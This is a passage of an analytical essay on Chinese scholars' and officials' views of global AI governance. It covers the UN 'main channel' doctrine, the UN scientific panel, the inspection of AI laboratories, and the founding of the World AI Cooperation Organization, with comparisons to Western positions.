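| An equal say in the rules | Kissinger and Allison's plan for Washington and Beijing to negotiate first; coalitions of democracies | A UN scientific panel; binding red lines that all states negotiate |
| A choice of its own rules | International approval of each large training run; a pause for states that never agreed to one | Common technical standards; national regulators with different laws |
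| Control of its technology and data | Miotti's single world AI facility; foreign inspectors who can open a model's files | Tests by national institutes; voluntary reports of incidents; export controls |

Chinese authors who defend national control need some other ground for objecting to export controls, because a government that withholds its chips is exercising control over its own technology. Gui argues that AI naturally spreads and that controls work against this tendency, which resembles Su and Jia's case against the nuclear analogy. Others appeal to equality or to a right to development.

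### A Western theory acquires a centre

Sovereignty explains why every state should take part, but not why one institution should be at the centre. Several Chinese authors argue for a central institution using the theory of the regime complex, although in the original Western theory a regime complex has no centre.

According to Gui's survey of the Western literature, Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" in a 2004 article on the rules for plant genetic resources. Robert Keohane and Victor later applied the idea to climate change. They placed the regime complex between full integration and full fragmentation, and attributed it to the distribution of interests, uncertainty, and links between institutions.

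Climate policy is an example of what the theory describes. The Carnegie paper lists the UN climate convention, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the IPCC, the Green Climate Fund, the G20 and a coalition of large cities, among others, none of which supervises the rest. The paper argues that AI suits a similar division of labour, but warns that discord among the major powers produced extreme fragmentation in cyberspace. To limit the damage from fragmentation, it calls for countries to negotiate shared principles early.

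Gui cites Lu Chuanying and John Mallery's 2018 article for the idea that a regime complex consists of loosely coupled mechanisms, and goes further by asking how governments could build one. Political scientists speak of "forum shopping" when a state picks whichever institution suits it, but Gui translates the term as "choosing a court" (选择法院) and explains it in its older legal sense, as a litigant's search for a favourable judge.

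The more important change is that Gui, citing the Chinese scholars Wang Mingguo and Zhu Xingyu, says regime complexes do have an informal hierarchy of core and peripheral institutions, and puts the UN at the core. Gui argues that the UN should act as an "umbrella" (伞) and coordinate work across fields because of its record and legitimacy. Gui also proposes two new UN centres. An assessment centre would share the latest scientific findings so that policymakers start from a common understanding, and a transparency centre would collect countries' AI regulations and companies' information about advanced civilian research.

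The Carnegie paper is Gui's source for the transparency centre. It also calls for an authoritative body to share scientific findings, but it does not put one organisation above the rest. Gui goes from observing that some institutions matter more than others to recommending that the UN should matter most. The UN's record gives that step limited support, since most countries had not yet put UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics into practice when Gui wrote.

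Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji of Fudan University complete the change in *以联合国为"主渠道"的全球人工智能治理进程* ("The Global AI Governance Process with the UN as Its 'Main Channel'", 2026). They call the present arrangement a "weak regime complex" (弱机制复合体) but do not define the term. The English phrase appears in a 2024 article by Huw Roberts and colleagues, which Jiang and Jiang cite on another point. In the sentence that uses the term, they also commend the main-channel idea as a contribution to China's "independent knowledge system", though half of the theory behind the idea is Western.

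Roberts and colleagues wanted governments to strengthen existing institutions and the links between them. Jiang and Jiang share that aim but want it done through the UN. They thus treat Western scholars' description of scattered institutions as a reason to have a centre.

The idea of a central body is not unique to China, however. Jiang and Jiang report that some scholars think the OECD is best placed to integrate fragmented AI governance because it acted early, has recognised expertise and can bring governments together. The OECD also hosts the secretariat of the Global Partnership on AI. The dispute is therefore partly about which organisation should be the centre. The OECD has the stronger case on expertise and speed, but the UN has broader membership.

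The UN also suits China. Lu Chuanying and colleagues advise Beijing to make the UN the main stage for AI governance, and in the same section they urge it to put forward its own plan and "strive for the leading role" (争取……主导权) in making the rules. Elsewhere in the report, they accuse Western governments of seeking that role. This does not refute the case for the UN, since a state can sincerely support a forum that benefits it. But states do not have equal power throughout the UN. Each has one vote in the General Assembly, whose resolutions on AI are not binding. The Security Council can bind all members, and China is one of the five states that can veto its decisions.

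### The main-channel doctrine

Chinese officials had called the UN the "main channel" since 2024 without saying exactly what they meant. Jiang and Jiang define the term in a footnote. By their definition, a main channel connects the separate mechanisms of a fragmented system, aligns their norms and provides a public guarantee, while other actors cooperate actively and take part widely. It does not have exclusive power to lead. It therefore has less authority than a "leader" (主导者), who can compel, and a wider task than a "coordinator" (协调者), whose work is technical.

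The definition makes the doctrine easier to accept because it does not require states to obey the UN. But if European and Chinese standards conflict, a coordinator would bring the two sides together rather than choose between them. Jiang and Jiang say that the main channel would align the standards, but they do not explain how. Their definition also includes the cooperation of others, so a UN that the strongest AI power ignores is not yet a main channel in their sense. They accept that the UN still falls short of the role.

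Their evidence begins with the UN's own work on AI. In July 2025 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, counted 729 AI projects across 53 UN bodies, 79 per cent more than a year earlier. More than fifty UN documents relate to AI. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on trustworthy AI and then a Chinese one on helping countries build AI capacity. Jiang and Jiang take this as a sign that both powers recognised the UN's central role.

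A count of projects measures how active the UN is, and it gives projects that apply AI to health or education the same weight as those that make rules. The two resolutions are better evidence, but only for 2024. The American one came from the Biden administration, and the next administration has taken the opposite view of the UN's role.

Jiang and Jiang also describe how others have responded. The European Union, the G7, Microsoft and Google welcomed the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that world leaders adopted in September 2024. Some governments and courts have put UN texts to use, which means more than welcoming them. Tanzania's national AI strategy draws on UNESCO's ethics recommendation, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations lists it among the sources of its AI guide, and Colombia's Constitutional Court cited it when ruling on the use of generative AI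 in the courts. Nearly a hundred countries have completed, started or planned UNESCO's assessment of their readiness for AI.

The figure of a hundred includes countries that have not begun, but it still suggests that UNESCO's work has spread since Gui wrote. The countries that rely most on these texts have no frontier developer, and the texts concern ethics and public administration more than the training of powerful models. The UN may already be something like a main channel for countries writing their first AI policy, while having little influence on frontier risk.

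Jiang and Jiang are frank about the UN's internal weaknesses:

- Many departments share the work, and none has overall charge of AI. The UN has created an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, but mandates still overlap, departments do not share resources well, and they may end up competing with one another.
- Most UN instruments on AI are guidelines and voluntary pledges, and it is often unclear whether anyone carries them out. The UN also has binding treaties that might apply, but no clear policy for using them. Jiang and Jiang ask how the Biological Weapons Convention could help keep AI out of weapons research, and how the convention against racial discrimination could apply to biased algorithms.
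- Members avoid sensitive subjects. The General Assembly's resolutions and the Compact say little about military AI, and the new scientific panel and Global Dialogue deal only with non-military uses. A consensus confined to the easy subjects, they warn, could keep governance shallow.

The last weakness is the hardest to fix. An office can take over scattered duties, but members avoid the subject of military AI because the UN includes all the rival powers and usually seeks their consensus. Universal membership is also the main reason Jiang and Jiang give for putting the UN first.

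Jiang and Jiang also discuss outside pressures, as governments race to invest in AI. The American Stargate project announced plans for 500 billion dollars of AI infrastructure over four years, and France announced 109 billion euros of investment. Jiang and Jiang fear that states in a hurry will relax their rules, and they cite the EU's turn towards simpler AI regulation.

They also accuse Washington of "unilateral hegemony" in pursuing worldwide adoption of American products and standards. As evidence, they contrast the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 with China's plan of the same month, which refers to international public goods. The comparison is uneven because the American document is largely a domestic strategy, while the Chinese one is a diplomatic text for other governments. China's industrial plans would be a fairer comparison.

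The remaining pressure comes from rules that governments write outside the UN. Jiang and Jiang name the EU's AI Act, the OECD's principles and a binding convention on AI and human rights. They attribute the convention to the EU, but it belongs to the Council of Europe, a separate organisation with many members outside the EU. The mistake matters a little because it makes an agreement open to countries on other continents look like a European bid for influence. Jiang and Jiang grant that these efforts can produce good practice. But they worry that some countries may lose interest in the UN, which depends on its members for money, staff and expertise, because small groups started earlier, agree faster and hold more similar views.

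Jiang and Jiang's diagnosis is careful, but their recommendations are thin. They say China should keep promoting its ideas, setting an example and sharing open-source technology. It should also support the UN in improving its own mechanisms, treating different cases differently and coordinating the various actors. These recommendations appear only in the last lines of the conclusion, and Jiang and Jiang don't say which UN departments should merge, which treaty to apply first, or how to bring military AI into the discussion.

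### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The panel and the Dialogue are the best test of the doctrine so far, since the UN designed both to include everyone. They grew out of a 39-member advisory body, with members from 33 countries, that Guterres set up in October 2023. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed, without a vote, to create the scientific panel of forty experts and the Dialogue, a forum where all governments can discuss the panel's findings. The panel assesses risks, opportunities and effects, but cannot tell governments what to do. The resolution set the first full Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

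Li Yan of CICIR calls the UN the "most universal, representative, and authoritative platform" and thinks the resolution moved it from ethical appeals towards scientific assessment and regular consultation. That is a fair description of the design. The panel also does much of what the assessment centre in Gui's proposal would have done, but the UN has not created anything like the transparency centre.

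Agreement has since become harder to reach. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. European governments voted with China, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Nine months later, the draft resolution on the UN's role in non-military AI won only 79 votes in committee, and the EU was among those objecting.

The two votes concerned different texts, so the difference between them does not simply show a fall in support. Many governments may welcome a panel of scientists and still resist a broader statement about the UN's authority. Even so, only 79 members, about two-fifths of the UN, voted for a resolution affirming its role, and a Chinese author who relies on the UN's representativeness now has to explain why. The vote fits Jiang and Jiang's own warning that UN members reach consensus most easily on subjects that require little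 of them.

### Western defenders of sovereignty

Washington's objection is also about sovereignty. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. Jiang and Jiang quote this statement and describe it as a direct blow to multilateral cooperation.

Their own doctrine does not propose centralised control, however. They define a main channel as one without the power to compel, and Kratsios's complaint would apply better to the agency that OpenAI's founders wanted. The panel has no such power either, so Washington's vote against it suggests that the Trump administration objects to a leading UN role even when the UN only gives advice.

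The two governments therefore draw opposite conclusions from similar language. Both insist that a state may choose its own rules and build its own technology. Beijing adds that states should have an equal say in common rules, which requires a forum for making them. Washington treats sovereignty as a reason to do without common rules, and the "AI sovereignty" that Kratsios recommended in New Delhi consists largely of buying American systems. A developing country that followed this advice would choose its own laws but depend on a foreign supplier. One that relied on Chinese open models would be less dependent, since it could keep any model it had downloaded, but it would still need China for new ones.

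A more moderate Western position accepts the UN but wants it to do less. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, written when the UN's advisory body was new, Ryan Nabil of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation in Washington argues against a single AI agency without a specific mandate. Nabil thinks one body would badly handle problems as different as autonomous weapons, facial recognition and poor countries' access to AI. Like Su and Jia, Nabil also says that governments have not agreed on which AI dangers to prevent.

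Nabil proposes that existing UN agencies work on AI in their own fields, write voluntary frameworks and advise governments that lack expertise. Jiang and Jiang praise much of the same activity, but they see the UN as the main channel for AI governance, while Nabil sees it as one provider among several, useful where it has an advantage. Nabil suggests, for example, that a joint research centre might work better among like-minded, technologically advanced countries. Jiang and Jiang cite similar advice from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, that the UN should concentrate on areas such as capacity building. They treat this advice as a contribution to the main channel, though it reads more naturally as an alternative to having one.

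Nabil and the two Fudan scholars also differ on military AI. Nabil advises the UN to begin with civilian uses, where governments disagree less, and to build a reputation before it tries anything harder. Jiang and Jiang agree that this order is practical but fear that the UN will never get to military AI.

### Inspectors in a national laboratory

Suppose the UN created an AI body on the principles these scholars defend, and the body asked to inspect a state-backed laboratory in Beijing or Shanghai. The serious conflict would be with national control, because an inspector would need to see the laboratory's code, data or model files to find out what it was training. Inspection would be consistent with equality if laboratories in California faced the same inspections. Equality would even count in favour of a universal system, since the usual complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty is that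 it binds some states more than others. The freedom to choose one's own rules would not rule out inspection either, because a government can consent to it by treaty.

Chinese authors discuss related issues but do not answer the question directly. Gui observes that governments are unwilling to give up much sovereignty and are therefore wary of a dedicated AI organisation. Gui is describing governments in general to explain why international rules are too vague, so this is hardly a defence of their attitude. In 2023 Lu Chuanying and colleagues reported Guterres's support for an AI equivalent of the IAEA, and judged that a more binding UN regulator might become the foundation of future rules. They raised no objection on grounds of sovereignty, and urged China to help conclude, by 2026, a legally binding agreement against the use of fully autonomous weapons.

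The Chinese government has been more cautious than Chinese scholars. In autumn 2023, around the time that report appeared, China abstained on the UN's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which Nabil notes was not even binding. India and Russia voted against it.

China has nevertheless accepted foreign inspectors in other fields. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and international inspectors visit its declared chemical sites, including commercial plants. The convention lets a host country cover sensitive equipment and limit what inspectors see, as long as it shows compliance in another way. As a recognised nuclear power, China need not open its reactors to the IAEA, but it has volunteered a list of facilities from which the agency may choose where to inspect. China consented to both arrangements beforehand and kept some control over access. The chemical convention imposes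 the same duties on every member, which makes it a better model than the IAEA for a body that puts equality first.

An AI laboratory would be harder to open to inspectors on those terms. At a chemical plant, an inspector can often take a sample and test for a banned substance without learning the whole production process. No equally simple test shows what an AI model can do while keeping the model itself secret. Until one exists, a government worried about espionage could reasonably refuse inspections, and the United States would have the same reason to refuse.

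The Chinese texts point towards something weaker than inspection. Gui's transparency centre would receive reports, and Gui also wants thorough testing before deployment, shared evaluation methods and a joint early-warning system among the major powers. A government could take part in all of these without admitting foreign inspectors. But a centre that only receives reports cannot tell honest reports from false ones, and rival governments are unlikely to restrain their own laboratories based on reports nobody can check.

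Trager and colleagues' certification scheme might narrow the gap because it would keep foreign inspectors out of the laboratory, which Chinese authors could accept more easily. They would probably object to the scheme's trade barriers, but without those barriers a country that was not certified would lose little. A body that puts sovereignty first could admit inspectors if every major power consented to the same inspections, but the scholars who want the UN at the centre have not yet proposed this.

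## Does the World AI Cooperation Organization put this scholarship into practice?

While Chinese scholars were arguing that the UN should come first, their government was founding its own international organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the day the foreign ministry published its action plan. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, and Xi announced the organisation the next day.

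### Members and record

The first signatories were China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve other Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Neither the United States nor any EU member was among them. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership.

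China's legislature voted on 6 November to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The decision is one sentence long and contains no reservations. China was the first member to ratify, almost four months after the ceremony. On 9 November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China would keep working to get the organisation running, Xinhua reported.

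So far, WAICO has only gained new signatures and China's ratification, and has yet to announce a programme of its own. The training places and other aid that Xi promised at the July conference are commitments by the Chinese government. Xinhua called WAICO the world's first intergovernmental organisation for AI. The Global Partnership on AI is older, but its founders launched it with a joint statement rather than a treaty.

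### What the agreement covers

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The agreement also commits members to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Xinhua's fuller account, *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) ("WAICO Will Focus on Three Areas of Work"), lists the agreement's subjects as purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision procedures and membership, but does not describe the organs, the voting rule or the budget.

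The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) plans to focus on helping countries build AI capacity through training, technical cooperation, policy exchange and joint research. It also plans to match countries that need AI systems with those that can supply them, encourage open-source development, support the UN and help carry out the Global Digital Compact. The RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, gives a more technical list of functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open source.

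The official accounts contain very little about frontier risk. They present safety as a general aim, using the word anquan (安全), which also means security. None of them mentions frontier models, verification or a duty to report incidents. Officials would hardly have left a power to inspect laboratories out of their summaries, since it would have been the agreement's most striking provision. Xinhua's reporters assure governments that membership will not bring "unnecessary constraints and limits" (不必要的约束和限制) on their AI development. That wording leaves room for some constraints, but the reporters name none.

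In the seven-model scheme, WAICO belongs mainly under distribution of benefits, with some coordination of standards. In his speech the next day, Xi called for early-warning systems and measures against loss of control, but none of the official accounts describes a role for WAICO in either.

### Scholars' proposals compared

Some of what Chinese scholars had recommended appears in WAICO's design, and some is missing.

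| Scholars | What they proposed | What officials have reported about WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and Yang | China should help build an international organisation for AI | China proposed it and hosts it |
| Li Yan | Begin with "small cooperation"; set risk thresholds | A limited group to begin with; no thresholds |
| Han and colleagues | A fund for projects in developing countries, and more votes for them | Capacity building comes first and members are equal; no fund |
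| Su and Jia | No central control; protect open development | No power to compel; support for open source |
| Gui | UN centres to assess the science and to collect information on advanced research | Policy exchange and joint research; neither centre |
| Jiang and Jiang | Strengthen the UN's own mechanisms | A separate body that promises to support the UN |

WAICO does more to put the proposals on development and openness into practice than those on safety. Gui and Li Yan both wanted a way to give governments more information about dangerous systems, and WAICO has no such function.

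The matches do not show that officials took ideas from these scholars. *From solo to symphony* (2026), an article in the state magazine China Today, traces WAICO to Xi's 2023 Initiative and to a UN resolution and a Chinese plan on capacity building. All three are government texts, and many of the scholars were quoting the same official language.

### A study of fifteen instruments

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares WAICO's proposed design with fourteen other AI governance instruments and institutions. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University, and the team finished its draft in June, a month before the signing.

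They recorded who may join each body and gave it one point for each of five signs of organisation: a secretariat, its own budget, a published charter, rules for voting and a fixed membership. They also scored the emphasis on each of several principles as 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index runs from −2 to +3. The EU's AI Act scores −2, which is possible only if it gets the maximum for rights and safety and zero for the other three. Development also has a separate score from 0 to 2. The table shows eight of the fifteen cases.

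| Instrument | Who may join | Orientation | Development | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 2 | 1 |
| China's 2023 Initiative | Any state | +1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | The group's members | +2.0 | 2 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Any state | +1.0 | 2 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and panel | Any state | 0.0 | 2 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | States with shared values | −1.0 | 1 | 4 |
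| Network of AI safety institutes | States with shared values | −1.0 | 0 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | EU members | −2.0 | 0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO's design combines three features that no existing multilateral body has together: membership open to any sovereign state, no test of a state's values or type of government, and an agenda built around development and the global gap in AI capability. Only China's 2023 Initiative has the same combination, and it is a declaration rather than an organisation.

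WAICO shares this combination with UNESCO's recommendation and the UN's Dialogue and panel, which are also open to every state and have the highest score for development. They differ from WAICO mainly in their attention to human rights, as the researchers acknowledge, so WAICO is distinctive partly because its design leaves human rights out. UNESCO's recommendation is also only half a point from the 2023 Initiative on the index, and slightly different scoring could put them in the same group. The team had not yet tested whether other coders would reach the same scores.

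The index also treats safety and development as opposites, so the two scores would cancel out for a text that strongly emphasised both. Chinese authors, however, usually present them as complementary.

The study ends by predicting that WAICO's members will mostly be developing countries largely absent from Western-led bodies, that its founding arrangements will set no political conditions for joining, and that few members will also belong to the Global Partnership on AI.

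The membership prediction was right but fairly safe, since the press had already reported which regions the invited countries came from. The official accounts mention no political condition and describe members as sovereign equals. The prediction about overlap holds with exceptions, because Brazil and Serbia belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership, whose December 2024 summit Serbia hosted. The agreement gives WAICO a founding charter, decision procedures and membership rules, which would raise its score on the organisation scale from one to at least three, although the secretariat and budget are still to come.

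### Beside the United Nations

WAICO is not part of the UN, which Chinese officials call the "main channel" of AI governance. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that the business magazine Caixin described the new body as an attempt to shape technology governance outside the UN system. When Guey and colleagues wrote, serious discussion of WAICO was still limited to policy commentary, so the arguments reconciling WAICO with the UN's role come mostly from officials, state media and academics writing for them.

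The usual defence is that WAICO supplements the UN. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The defence also fits Jiang and Jiang's definition of a main channel, which allows for other bodies as long as they cooperate with the main channel. But in Xinhua's account, the agreement commits WAICO only to exploring cooperation with the UN and other organisations. Neither that account nor Xinhua's report of Guo's remarks uses the phrase "main channel". *China Today* credits Xi with recognising the UN's "central role", but the official English text of the speech uses the weaker phrase "important role".

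Another answer is that WAICO is preparation for the UN. Guey and colleagues think this reading fits the design best: developing countries would agree on a common position in Shanghai and then take it to wider forums. They call such a body "a caucus with an address". Li Yan's "small cooperation" that drives "large mechanisms" would work similarly. Supporters of this approach could point to the UN's difficulty in reaching agreement, but WAICO has not yet presented a joint position anywhere.

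Xi called the organisation an answer to the call of the Global South, as Chinese officials had before the signing, according to CGTN (2026). The Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026) ("In Global AI Governance, Action Is What Matters") justifies it by citing fragmented governance and the serious underrepresentation of developing countries. Underrepresentation is a good objection to the G7 or the safety-institute network, but a weaker reason to set up a body beside the UN, where developing countries already have most of the votes. Adding another organisation also makes governance more fragmented.

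The better argument for WAICO is that it could offer practical help. None of the eight Western and like-minded instruments in the study has the highest score for development. The UN does aim to support development, but it depends on its members for money and staff. WAICO could add some of both if China pays for it.

Academics writing in the state press have made larger claims. In *Beyond competition* (Global Times, 2026), Josef Gregory Mahoney of East China Normal University says WAICO rejects zero-sum thinking, and cites Kenyan farmers who use crop-monitoring systems developed with Chinese teams. These projects show what China can offer, but they cannot be evidence for WAICO, which was four days old when the article appeared.

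### A rival bloc?

A critic can make the Chinese scholars' complaint about early rule-writers against WAICO too, since China proposed it, its headquarters will be in Shanghai, and its functions include harmonising technical standards. If 38 governments adopt standards drafted there, foreign companies could face the disadvantage that Gao Longxu predicted for Chinese ones. Guey and colleagues see WAICO as "competitive regime creation", a political science term for dissatisfied states building new institutions to challenge the old ones.

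The critic can add that WAICO lacks the members it would need to govern frontier AI. Of the countries known to have signed, only China has companies close to the frontier. WAICO therefore cannot restrain laboratories in California, and none of its reported functions would let it restrain those in China. Sceptics cited in the study also ask who will pay, who will decide, and how a body open to everyone can make effective rules.

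WAICO's defenders have a fairly good reply to the charge that it forms a bloc. Joining does not limit a country's cooperation with others, according to Xinhua, and some members already work with both sides. Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, who signed the Shanghai agreement, also signed a statement in Washington on an AI Opportunity Partnership, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*. WAICO is therefore less closed than critics suggest. But the worry about standards remains, because a country can belong to several organisations and still adopt the technical rules of only one.

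The absence of the United States is weak evidence against WAICO in particular, since it also voted against the membership of the UN's purely advisory panel. No EU member signed the agreement in July either, and this is stronger evidence because European governments voted for the UN panel.

The defenders' best reply on frontier risk is that WAICO has a different purpose. *The Republic of Belarus became a co-founder*, from Belarus's Ministry of Communications and Informatization, describes WAICO as a way to unite countries' efforts to develop AI. Nobody expects Gavi to inspect vaccine laboratories, and an organisation that trains officials in Togo or Laos can be useful without American members. This reply works for WAICO as a development body, but it is hard to reconcile with *China Today*'s claim that WAICO is where the world will reach consensus on AI.

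Even a development body could contribute to safety. Many members are likely to run Chinese open-weight models, and they could share reports of accidents and misuse without accepting inspections. Chinese scholars have already thought about how to do this. Gui, for example, proposes a transparency centre and a joint early-warning system, though these are intended for the UN and the major powers.

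## Why does development stand beside safety in Chinese writing?

Many Chinese scholars count a country's lack of AI among the failures of global governance, alongside accidents and misuse. They would therefore not separate spreading AI from safety as neatly as WAICO's defenders, who can say that it exists to spread AI and that safety is a job for other bodies.

### From exclusion to a duty to justify

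The argument starts from the claim that AI can harm countries that don't have it. Poor countries have often industrialised by offering cheap labour. Zhang Dongdong, citing the diplomat Fu Ying, fears that AI in rich countries could wipe out this advantage or make latecomers miss the chance to industrialise. Gu Dengchen, Liu Ming and colleagues (2024) expect investors to favour economies that have already automated. Their draft, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI Governance and China's Approach"), comes from Alibaba and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance.

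Zhang then argues that inequality damages governance. Countries short of computing power, algorithms and data have little to spend on regulating AI and little say in international talks. The countries with the technology write the rules, and the gap widens. If that is right, a body that governed AI without addressing the AI divide would help preserve it.

If so, anyone who proposes a rule that slows the spread of AI owes an explanation to the countries still waiting for it. A year's delay to a diagnostic tool is a much more serious loss in a district with no radiologist than in a city full of specialists. Gu and colleagues do not put it in these terms, but they warn governments against treating possible risks as if they had already arrived. They close by calling a failure to develop "the greatest insecurity and the greatest risk".

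This reasoning is convincing against heavy rules on ordinary products, but less so against a limit on frontier training, which would leave existing tools in use. Poorer countries may want such a limit, since a virus engineered with AI would reach them too. In their last line, Gu and colleagues also overlook the difference between losses that later growth can repair and those it cannot, although elsewhere they call preventing loss of control and misuse the central international issue. Two of the four authors work for Alibaba, which sells cloud computing and publishes open models, and the draft presents falling cloud prices as a route to fairer access.

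Chinese specialists do not all rank development and safety alike. Backer (2024), an American law professor, highlighted five Chinese essays on AI governance. The title of Lang Ping's essay calls preventing risk the main goal, while the title of Li Yan's centres on balancing security and development. Fifteen Chinese institutions also adopted that balance as a principle in China Daily's *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024).

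### A right to development

The right to development (发展权) comes from human rights diplomacy. In 1986 the UN General Assembly declared development an inalienable human right of every person and all peoples, and asked states to cooperate to achieve it. The United States cast the only vote against. The declaration is not binding, and governments still disagree about whether it obliges rich countries to help poor ones.

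The Chinese foreign ministry's claim about AI is narrower than the right to development that the UN declared in 1986. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative gives development and security equal weight and says all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI. Other countries could respect those rights just by not interfering. The 1986 right could also require them to provide money, training or technology, so a scholar who moves from the AI claim to the 1986 right asks much more of rich states.

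Cai Cuihong (2025), in *Global AI Governance*, seems to present development as a right in Chinese but not in English. The English abstract describes China's approach as "emphasizing the balance between development and security". In the Chinese abstract that Fudan University posted in March 2026, the phrase becomes 发展权与安全并重, equal weight for security and the *right* to development. The article appeared in an English-language journal, so the stronger Chinese wording may be a translator's choice.

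Zhang asks China to support developing countries' demand for a right to develop AI autonomously (自主发展权利), and pairs this with protecting their cultures. The right Zhang describes mainly protects a country from foreign values and standards. Cai's Chinese phrase better fits a claim to material help.

Citing Stanford's 2024 index, Gu and colleagues report that American developers produced 61 notable models in 2023 and Chinese developers 15. They also report that Stanford's university cluster has just over 700 graphics processors and a Harvard institute's has 600, about 3 per cent of the number in Microsoft's largest. The AI divide therefore separates companies from universities as well as rich countries from poor ones, and aid between governments would not close all of it.

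### What Zhang and Cai add to the official language

Each of the three "deficits" that Zhang matches to Xi's initiatives is a shared problem that governments lack effective institutions to deal with.

| Deficit | What Zhang thinks has gone wrong | Xi's initiative | What Zhang proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Rich countries take most of the gains and set the agenda; Washington blocks China's access to technology | Global Development Initiative (2021) | Build digital infrastructure, education and research in developing countries |
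| Security | Some states worry about future existential threats, others about present harms such as surveillance; terms and standards differ | Global Security Initiative (2022) | Agree on neutral definitions, then cooperate on risk assessment and standards |
| Civilisation | Western governments treat their own values as universal and form technology alliances around them | Global Civilisation Initiative (2023) | Start from UNESCO's ethics recommendation and search for common ground |

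Official texts place development and security side by side. Zhang adds an account of how inequality weakens governance. Following the UN advisory body's interim report, Zhang would also measure success by how far AI helps to achieve the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. Zhang writes that the three initiatives need to be tested in practice and corrected where they fall short, which is unusual in an article of this kind.

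The deficit of civilisation is the least convincing of the three. Zhang says that cultural differences stop governments from agreeing on values, but then recommends UNESCO's text, which puts human rights and dignity first and which every member adopted. Zhang also sorts some issues oddly, placing the question of whether AI will escape human control under development, while security covers faulty data, opaque algorithms and military use. On whether innovation or regulation should come first, Zhang answers that policy should balance everyone's interests, which does not help a government that has to choose.

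Cai gives more weight to power outside governments. Cai argues that technology companies and standards bodies have become "quasi-governance actors", while countries of the Global South remain weak in setting agendas, making rules and obtaining resources. The 2023 Initiative welcomes companies as participants in governance but does not treat their power as a cause of inequality. If Cai is right, equal votes at the UN would help less than Chinese diplomats suggest, because standards committees may settle questions before governments vote on them.

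In Cai's account, China offers "technological autonomy combined with openness", more cooperation among developing countries, and help with building capacity. Autonomy and openness are in tension, because a government that wants to control its own technology will sooner or later want to withhold some of it from other countries.

### What the idea has produced

China's main diplomatic result is the resolution on AI capacity-building that the General Assembly adopted by consensus in July 2024. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to Gu and colleagues. The resolution is non-binding and commits no money. It encourages countries to help developing ones build AI capacity and gain more say in governance. It also calls for an open, fair and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase that Chinese diplomats can use against export controls.

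The foreign ministry followed in September 2024 with a capacity-building plan that promised ten training programmes and workshops for developing countries by the end of 2025. Xi later pledged 5,000 training places over five years. If these were shared equally among the roughly 130 developing countries in the Group of 77, each would get about 38, or fewer than eight a year. If they all went to WAICO's other 37 founding members, each would get about 27 a year. Training on this scale could make a real difference to a small regulator, but would hardly affect the gap in computing power.

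Open models probably matter more. In 2024 Alibaba released its Qwen2 family in five sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the smallest needs about one gigabyte of memory, which fits on a phone, and the largest about 144 gigabytes, which requires a server. A ministry without a data centre can run the small model but not the large one, even though both are free. Alibaba's research academy also built SeaLLMs for languages such as Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian, for which training text is scarce, and extended the vocabulary to handle non-Latin scripts. The case for diffusion is most practical here, because speakers of these languages get tools that Western developers had less reason to build.

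### Access as a bargain or as an entitlement

Western authors also propose sharing benefits, but usually in exchange for commitments, as Stafford and Trager do. The obvious precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, but only for states that keep their promises not to spread or acquire weapons. Chinese official texts and most of the scholars attach no comparable condition. Their position is that a country should have access because it has a right to develop, whatever it has agreed to about safety.

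Unlike an entitlement, the bargain gives a poor country a reason to accept safeguards and lets the supplier stop if the recipient uses the technology for attacks. But the supplier usually decides whether a recipient has complied, and can cite safety when its reasons are political. Nuclear suppliers added export conditions outside the treaty, and many developing countries complained that they received the controls and little of the technology. This history gives Chinese scholars good reason to suspect that an AI bargain would have the same result.

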